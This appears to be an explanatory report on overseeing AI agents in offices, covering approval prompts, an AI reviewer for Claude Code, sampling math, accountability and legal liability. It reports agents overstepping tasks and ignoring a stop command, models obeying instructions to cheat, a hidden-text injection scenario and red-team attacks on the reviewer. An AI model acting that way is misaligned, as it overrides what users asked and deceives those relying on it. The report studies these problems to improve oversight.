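Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The arrangement of that information may also have helped, but this is less certain. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The last version also takes about 17 seconds longer per request than the short description, which adds nearly half an hour to a day with 100 requests. People still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

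People may also approve an action that goes beyond the task because it looks helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided whether to approve each action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 12 let it read recent bank transactions.

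Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve each action (interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A firm that sorts actions into tiers would gain little if it put nearly everything in the tier that needs approval. However, the simulation did not put anyone's own money or data at risk, and some participants may have wanted the extra help.

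Fewer, better-timed requests for confirmation can also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculated when to ask during a task by weighing the interruption against the work that would have to be redone after an error. In a test with 48 people, this method took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% preferred it.

### A second AI system as the approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most permission prompts with an AI reviewer. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review. For riskier actions, a quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reconsiders whatever was flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent has to find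 a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

In Anthropic's original tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

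By August 2026, Anthropic could compare the reviewer with the 1,053 testers. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers had seen. The testers, who were fatigued, refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, but users may choose manual approval for riskier projects. Apollo Research, an outside company, also attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples. The reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

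All these tests are about judging whether an action is dangerous, which is easier than judging whether a piece of office work is good. The automated judge in the Remote Labor Index was far too lenient about the quality of work. A second AI system can therefore take over many routine approvals, but a person still has to review the finished work.

### Reviewing the finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew basic Python each complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

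In 65 of the 71 cases where participants failed, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Many of these checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code, could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would have exposed the error. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it.

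Knowledge of the subject helped more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often delegated to agents did no better than those who rarely did. The comparison by skill included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. A firm should still choose a reviewer who could do the work, and ask that person to write down what could be wrong before opening the result.

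Showing reviewers more of the agent's steps doesn't necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Some justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

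An agent can also reach a correct result by a faulty method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range. A reviewer who checked only the number would have accepted a method that could fail on the next group of flies.

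### Whether people can remain good supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these are not just lapses by careless users. In their view, supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan, approve its actions and foresee their consequences, all at the same time. The agent produces information faster than a person can assess it.
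2. When a system rarely needs help, people stop watching it closely. They are then least prepared for the rare failure that matters most.
3. People who delegate a task practise it less and lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, they may train agents on the decisions of tired reviewers. This would reward confident reports that are easy to skim, which would weaken the next review.

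The experiments above support the second step well. The third is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from chat assistants and from self-reports. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that frequent users of agents were worse at finding defects, though a single session can't measure a gradual loss of skill. The fourth step is a risk, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential effect.

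Passi and Singh reach a similar conclusion from their fieldwork, but the two works are not independent because Passi is an author of both. The fallacy in their title is the belief that placing a person in the process is enough to supervise it. They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide for intervention, for example with a pause button, because this is easier than explaining what the agent has done. But a person who can't tell when something is going wrong won't know when to press the button. Summer Yue knew what was wrong when she told OpenClaw to stop deleting her email, but she still lacked control over it.

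Firms and developers can respond to this pessimism by redesigning oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves make detailed proposals. Some slow the reviewer down at important moments. A reviewer might have to record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. Others save the reviewer's attention, for example by having the agent finish a unit of work and present all its changes together. Firms could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate reviewers and give them breaks, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They should not let anyone who benefits from a result approve it.

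Nobody has tested these measures together, but some results suggest that oversight can improve. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of silent defects before they were shown how their first three solutions had performed, and 51% afterward. Practice may explain part of the rise. The effect of a single reminder probably doesn't last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This last group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it is a reason to plant errors regularly rather than once.

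Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge two problems with redesign. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Measuring how long reviewers take and how often they disagree is also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge their performance.

They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. They agree with the second, that better tools will help, but point out that an interface can't fix a reviewer's lack of expertise or an exhausting schedule. They answer the third, that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, by arguing that no one has demonstrated such models and that current rules require oversight.

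Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes, because they add friction without necessarily making anything safer. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement. They disagree more about how much human review an automated reviewer can replace. The experiments so far mainly cover coding and short simulated tasks.

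### Working out how much a sample reveals

A firm that can't review everything can check a sample. Suppose an agent produces 200 outputs a week, each with a 3% chance of containing a serious error, independently of the others. That makes six errors in an average week. The chance that 20 randomly chosen outputs include at least one is:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

In more than half the weeks, the reviewer would see no errors and might conclude that all was well. The sample would contain an average of 0.6 errors, leaving 5.4 among the unchecked outputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the reviewer would have to check 99 outputs, about half the total.

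The result also depends on the reviewer recognising every error. If reviewers noticed only 39% of errors, the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed silent defects, the chance of finding one would fall from 46% to 21%.

Choosing outputs by risk improves the odds. Suppose 40 of the 200 involve a new supplier, an unusually large amount or a missing document, and that these contain four of the six expected errors. Their error rate is then 10%, compared with 1.25% for the other 160. The reviewer still checks only 20:

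| Which 20 outputs the reviewer checks | Chance of including at least one error | Average number of errors included |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 46% | 0.6 |
| 20 from the risky group | 88% | 2.0 |
| 15 from the risky group and 5 from the rest | 81% | 1.6 |

Checking only the risky group works best if the firm has identified the risks correctly. If it has not, and the group's true error rate is 1%, the chance that the checks include an error falls to 18%. The reviewer would also never learn about errors in the other outputs. Using five of the weekly checks on a random sample of those other outputs reduces the chance of including an error only slightly, and over 13 weeks the random checks have a 56% chance of including at least one error.

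Errors often aren't independent. A faulty update might cause 60 errors in one week and none in the next nine, which is the same 3% on average. A random sample of 20 outputs from the bad week would almost certainly include at least one error. But checking only the sample would leave dozens of errors in place, so a reviewer who finds one should look for its cause and for similar cases.

Checking a sample of an agent's work is much better at detecting a recurring fault than at stopping a particular error. At ten minutes each, checking 20 items out of 200 takes just over three hours, while checking all 200 takes 33. Saving that time is reasonable for internal summaries that someone can correct later, but it is a poor reason to release 180 payments unchecked.

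### What a reviewable record contains

Every form of review depends on a record of what the agent did. A complete log may be too long to use. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. An agent's own summary is shorter but may be false, so Hossain and colleagues built their record from the actions and effects that separate software observed, not from the agent's account.

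For the invoice agent, a usable record would contain:

- **Actions.** What the agent opened, changed or sent, when, and whether each attempt succeeded. Software outside the agent should write this part.
- **Sources.** The document and page behind each figure, and the files from which the agent built any new one. In the auditor example, this would show that the report contained full invoice rows.
- **Decisions.** The original instructions, the choices the agent made, such as treating two similar supplier names as one company, and each approval or refusal by a person. An approval should name the person and the exact action they saw. If the agent later changes the amount or the recipient, it needs a new approval.
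- **Open problems.** Missing documents, failed steps, assumptions and checks that nobody has done. A program should check the agent's list against the recorded actions.
- **A way to undo the work.** The earlier version of each changed file or entry, the steps to restore it, and a list of actions that nobody can reverse, such as sent emails.

Passi and Singh recommend letting users click part of the output to see the steps that produced it. A reviewer who doubts an amount could then go straight to its invoice instead of reading the log from the beginning. They also advise organisations to secure access to the relevant logs before adopting an agent, because a vendor may be less willing to share them after a failure.

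*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help people save their attention for actions that aren't. The firm should also test the undo procedure on a copy of its data before the agent starts work, because an agent can be wrong about what is recoverable, as Replit's agent was.

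## Who is accountable inside an organisation

A good record shows what an agent did, but someone still has to answer for it. If an agent sends a client a wrong figure, the firm can't discipline the agent, dismiss it or make it pay for the damage. People therefore have to be accountable, even though they may not have seen the figure before it was sent.

When a colleague signs off on something, everyone knows who is responsible. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that when an agent approves something, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided in advance who will be. *Who Produces?* similarly describes how AI produces more of the documents and code in office work while people remain accountable for them.

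Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences. One manager told them that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". They ran an experiment to measure the gap.

### The AI employee experiment

The 1,261 managers in the study first answered a survey. In it, 23% said their firms list AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. Of the firms with agents on their charts, 31% have more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the other firms.

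About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to find planted errors in up to five documents, which were job descriptions for human resources managers and budgets for finance managers. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers randomly varied who had supposedly written them:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
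- ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's chart
- Alex, a human employee in the same position.

Afterwards, the managers divided responsibility for the documents between themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system. They also said whether they wanted another reviewer. The researchers expected most managers to want one if asking had no downside, so they added a version of the question that put reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for a reviewer gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more.

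Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Among managers whose firms list agents on their charts, it did. In this table, the last column adds the estimated effect of the label to the average for the tool:

| Outcome in firms with agents on their charts | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
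| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Managers who asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility that managers gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility that they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The review score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. It fell by about 16%, while requests for another reviewer rose by 44%. These managers' scores did not fall when the author was the human Alex, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result.

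*Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, sees the extra requests for help as passing the buck. But the label also raised, by about 17 percentage points, the share of these managers who chose correctly whether to ask for help, given how many errors they had caught. Most had missed more than half of the errors, so asking was usually sensible. They may have checked less carefully but also been more willing to admit it.

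### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If 23% of the final sample worked at firms with agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The estimates are therefore imprecise. The label's effect on the review score was 0.08 worse than in other firms, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16. The evidence is stronger for requests for another reviewer, where the difference was 25 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 42. It is weakest for the shift in blame, where the intervals include zero.

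A team that compares enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the team chose this comparison before seeing the data. In the finding's favour, the researchers asked about the charts before the experiment began. They also compared managers by daily AI use, industry and firm size, and none of those comparisons showed the same pattern.

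Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that adding an agent to an organisation chart makes managers careless. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but couldn't randomise which managers worked at firms with agents on their charts. Those firms are larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and may differ in other ways that matter. The managers were also reviewing invented documents under time pressure, and no client would be harmed by an error they missed.

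The March 2026 draft was marked as preliminary. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a July version with a new subtitle still had the 16% fall in the subgroup and little change for most managers. The Boston Consulting Group's summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) and O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) both give an 18% fall in the errors managers found, without mentioning that the effect was confined to a minority. In the whole sample, the share of errors caught differed by less than half a percentage point.

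A firm that lists agents on its organisation chart has good reason to plant a few errors and see whether its managers catch them. The experiment is too small to be used to predict how many they will miss.

### Vague goals and cheating

People can also distance themselves from an agent's work before it starts, through the way they give instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in a series of 13 experiments. In the first ones, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a 1 as a 6 paid five cents extra. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a simple program:

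| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as liars, or have others see them that way. This reluctance leads people to give up some dishonest gains. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, but turning a dial towards profit leaves the lie to the program and lets the person claim not to have known what it would do. The results were almost the same when participants could choose whether to delegate.

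The 15% probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings was classed as honest, and about 14% of people choosing at random would have landed on it. However, the main findings also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language, and the results were milder when participants did the same. They asked for cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, and asked for no more of it from a machine than from a person. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they wanted a machine to declare 83% of the income and a person to declare 85%.

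People and machines differed far more in whether they obeyed. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded, so current agents may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a specific ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions; general reminders about honesty were less effective.

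Delegating to artificial agents can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game in which a group has to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people tended to choose human delegates who would give the least to others, so using a delegate to behave selfishly is not new.

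A sales director who tells an agent to "raise renewals by 10%" is much like someone turning the dial. If the agent then misleads customers, the director can truthfully say that nobody asked it to. A human salesperson might have refused, or at least complained. The firm can weaken this excuse by keeping a record of the original instruction and holding whoever set the goal accountable for the predictable ways an agent might reach it.

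### The responsibility gap

The director might reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias developed this argument for machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
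2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control while the machine works as its manual describes. If the machine is defective, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.

In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and the lift was working as designed.

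*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that such gaps exist but argues that people should sometimes welcome them. His argument is unlikely to comfort a client who has received a wrong figure.

Office agents give a more practical reason to doubt the third step. Nobody can predict which figure an agent will get wrong, but a firm that has tested the agent knows roughly how often it makes mistakes. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such a machine without proper warnings. By the same reasoning, a firm can be responsible for letting an agent email clients unchecked. Matthias sets aside human checking because one of his examples is a diagnostic system for places with no expert, but most offices have someone who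 could check the figure.

The argument is also mainly about blame. Accountability, meaning a duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, can be assigned before anything goes wrong. For example, a government minister answers for a department's mistakes even when other people made them.

When something goes wrong, people usually blame someone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants who thought the AI had played a leading part still held developers responsible. These results show how people judge such cases, which may differ from how they should judge them.

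### The moral crumple zone

The blame may also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. Blaming the nearest human in this way protects the technology at that person's expense.

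One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. An office worker who approves an agent's email from a summary that omits the source is similarly relying on misleading information.

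Elish accepts that the operators did make the accident worse, and the crumple zone concept doesn't settle how much of the blame they deserved. That depends on what they could see and do. If partial control were a complete excuse, every approver could use it and the responsibility gap would return.

When managers in the Wiles experiment judged their own responsibility, they shifted blame from themselves to the AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when people judge someone else, they can see that person as more responsible for having worked with AI. An approver may therefore feel less responsible for an agent's mistake while colleagues blame them more.

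### Four ways to assign accountability

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to prepare monthly reports. The agent opens an outdated spreadsheet and drafts an email telling a client that it has $480,000 in the bank, when it has $180,000. An account manager reads the agent's summary and approves the email, and the client signs a lease it can't afford.

The firm then discovers that staff had left the old spreadsheet in the folder and that the technology team had given the agent access to all of it. A week earlier, the vendor had released an update that made the agent worse at recognising outdated files. The firm could have assigned accountability in four ways:

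| Arrangement | Who answers for the figure | What they can put right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of client reporting, who runs the agent | Its instructions, its files and the amount of checking | The owner may lack the authority or time to do any of this. |
| Approver as owner | The account manager who approved the email | Their own checking | If the agent may send emails without approval, there is no approver. |
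| Shared with the vendor | The firm and the vendor together | The faulty update | Each can point to the other while the client waits. |
| Central team | The head of the team that runs all the firm's agents | Access, logs and the same fault in other agents | The team doesn't know the client well enough to find $480,000 suspicious. |

Wiles told HCAMag that each agent should have a human owner who is held responsible if it does something wrong. She and her colleagues would also set minimum standards for reviewing important work, and make sure that a request for a second review doesn't replace the first review. Their experiment did not test whether naming an owner improves checking.

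Naming an owner for an agent can also achieve very little. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes companies that set up committees, wrote policies and put an executive in charge of AI, and calls this the easy part. An owner, such as the head of client reporting, also needs the power to pause the agent, change its access and assign staff to check its work. Without that power, or with 50 agents to look after, the owner takes the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

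The account manager had the last chance to stop the email, so holding the approver accountable seems fair, but the approver's interests may differ from the firm's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who decide rationally how much to delegate and check. Even without automation bias, they may check too little if their incentives don't match the institution's priorities. If the account manager has to approve 30 reports by the evening and each takes ten minutes to check, proper checking would take five hours. Blaming the manager afterwards won't help unless the firm provides that time. It is more reasonable to hold the approver to a specific check, such as comparing each balance with the bank statement.

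The vendor has to be involved, since nobody at the accounting firm can repair the update. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* says delegating to an agent is like delegating to people. A firm that hires a contractor to write its reports still has to answer to the client for them, and the same should apply when it uses an agent. Sharing responsibility with the vendor could also weaken the pressure on the firm's own staff. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants blamed the user less when a developer was added to the story, but judged the AI about the same. Whether the vendor owes compensation is a legal matter.

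A central team could quickly find out which other agents had used old files since the update. BNY monitors its digital employees as closely as its other technology. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) quotes BNY's chief information officer as saying that accountability "always remains with our people". The client in this example would still need to know which person to call.

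The accounting firm should probably name an owner in the department that serves the client and give everyone else narrower duties. The approver would answer for the bank statement check, the central team for access and logs, and the vendor for repairs. This is a judgement based on one invented case, since none of the experiments compared ways of assigning accountability. An owner who expects punishment has a reason to hide mistakes, so the firm should also make it safe to report them, as *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends for near misses.

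### Employee, teammate or tool

People who favour treating agents as employees mostly want them to be managed like employees. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends giving agents defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations, and keeping humans responsible for oversight. He argues that this also makes an agent's contribution easier to understand and improves adoption.

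Ferrazzi and Smith think "teammate" is broadly the right word for software that takes part in the work, as long as a person stays accountable. They found that people treat agents as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert, and that each view brings its own mistake. For example, people may fail to question an agent they see as an expert, or waste time correcting one they see as an intern when it no longer needs correction. An agent may also need different treatment from one task to the next, so a permanent title is a poor guide to how closely to supervise it.

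O’Donnell calls the employee label a branding exercise that is convenient when something goes wrong. He also quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks companies should design agents to improve what people can do instead of marketing them as replacements. The label can upset staff too. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like people, and then withdrew some of their "rights" after criticism. One manager in the Wiles study said that putting AI on the chart was a good way to make people feel replaceable, according to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

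The experiment offers limited support to either side. In their summary, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues stress that the employee label did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI. But about 90% of the managers who were told that a tool had written the documents already wanted to adopt AI, so the label could not have raised that figure much. Rogelberg reports that managers in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about being replaced. But in the March draft, the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. These worries were more common where leaders already spoke of AI as a teammate, but this is only a correlation.

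The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. In the article he co-wrote, Kropp tells firms not to treat agents like employees, but he told Rogelberg that he doesn't object to naming agents or putting them on the organisation chart, as long as firms manage the effect on everyone else. The roles, limits and evaluations that Fuller describes would work just as well for software that nobody calls an employee.

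Krass describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin. After an error, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. If the organisation chart also named Kevin's owner, they could ask someone able to change Kevin's instructions.

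## Who is legally liable for what an agent does

Courts decide who must honour a contract or compensate a client, even when a firm has named an owner for each of its agents. They can order only people and organisations to pay. So far they have mostly treated AI agents as tools, so the firm that uses an agent is usually the first to be held liable for what the agent does. Whether the vendor must pay too depends on the type of harm, the country and the contract between the two companies.

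### Why software is not an agent in law

The legal meaning of "agent" is much older than AI. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. An agent can commit the principal to a contract in two main ways:

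- **Actual authority** exists when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action.
- **Apparent authority** exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did.

Suppose a firm introduces a clerk to a supplier as its buyer, then privately tells the clerk not to order more than 10 chairs. A clerk who orders 20 lacks actual authority, but the firm must still pay because the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit. The firm can then claim its loss from the clerk.

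According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. A program can't consent to anything or owe its user loyalty, and a firm that uses one can't recover a loss from it.

An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully the employer chose and supervised that person. Software is not an employee, so someone harmed by an AI agent usually has to base a claim on something else, such as the firm's own carelessness or a defect in the product.

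### How software can still make a contract

American law dealt with automated contracting long before language models. Every state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it, but still treats the program as a tool.

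Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which under the official comments includes acts carried out through an electronic agent. The drafters reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts room to adapt.

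### One licence ordered, a hundred bought

Suppose a design firm tells its agent to buy one licence for a drawing program, at $600 a year. The agent logs in to the firm's account on the seller's website and orders 100 licences, and the site charges the firm $60,000. Nobody at either company looks at the order until the next day.

The firm probably has a contract for all 100 licences. Section 14 removes the objection that no human reviewed the order. The firm gave the agent access to the account and the means to pay, so a court would probably treat the order as the firm's own act. A court that applied apparent authority by analogy would probably reach the same result, because the instruction to buy one licence was private and the seller saw only an ordinary order from a registered customer.

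The answer could change if the seller had seen the limit. A seller that received a signed mandate for one licence could hardly claim it believed the firm wanted 100.

The firm still has several possible ways out:

| Way to undo the purchase | When it would work | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's refund policy | The terms allow returns or cancellation. | The period may be short, or the policy may exclude business licences. |
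| The error rule in section 10 of the Act | An individual makes a mistake with a seller's automated system that offers no chance to correct it, and reports it promptly without using the goods. | The firm's software made the mistake, not an individual. |
| An agreed checking procedure | Both sides agreed to a confirmation step, and the seller skipped it. | Few ordinary online shops agree to one with each customer. |
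| Unilateral mistake | The seller had reason to know of the error, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. | A court may decide that the firm took this risk by using an agent that it knew could err. |
| Misrepresentation | The seller's website misled the agent, for example with hidden text telling it to order more. | The firm would need a record of what the agent read. |

Unilateral mistake is the firm's most promising argument if the order looked wrong. If the seller knew that the firm had only six employees, or the agent had written "for our new designer" in the order notes, the firm could argue that the seller should have noticed the mistake. But if the seller's system is also automated, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

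Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trader sued. The majority looked at what the programmer of the trader's software knew and intended, found no knowledge of a mistake, and ruled for the trader. One judge dissented, saying the test should be what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the price.

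The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A language model given the same request may order one licence today and 100 tomorrow, and its developer doesn't know about either purchase. A court would therefore learn little about an agent's order from the programmer's state of mind.

Whichever argument the firm prefers, it should tell the seller at once and leave the extra licences unused. If it gives them to staff after discovering the error, a court may conclude that it has accepted the purchase.

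### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked about reduced bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and the chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund.

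Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

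The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's false answer and lost money. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, because the tribunal handles small claims. It also didn't make the airline liable for every wrong answer, since the claim depended on a lack of reasonable care. Air Canada might have had a better defence if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, but it would still have had to explain why its web page and chatbot disagreed.

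### Workday and the rejected applicants

Moffatt's claim was against the company that used the software, whereas Derek Mobley sued a vendor, the business software company Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools. He was rejected for every one, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

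The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the central claim against Workday to proceed, despite the company's argument that federal discrimination law covers employers, not their software suppliers. The relevant laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers delegate a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it can be liable as their agent. The agent here is Workday, the company, so the ruling is consistent with the rule that software itself can't be an agent.

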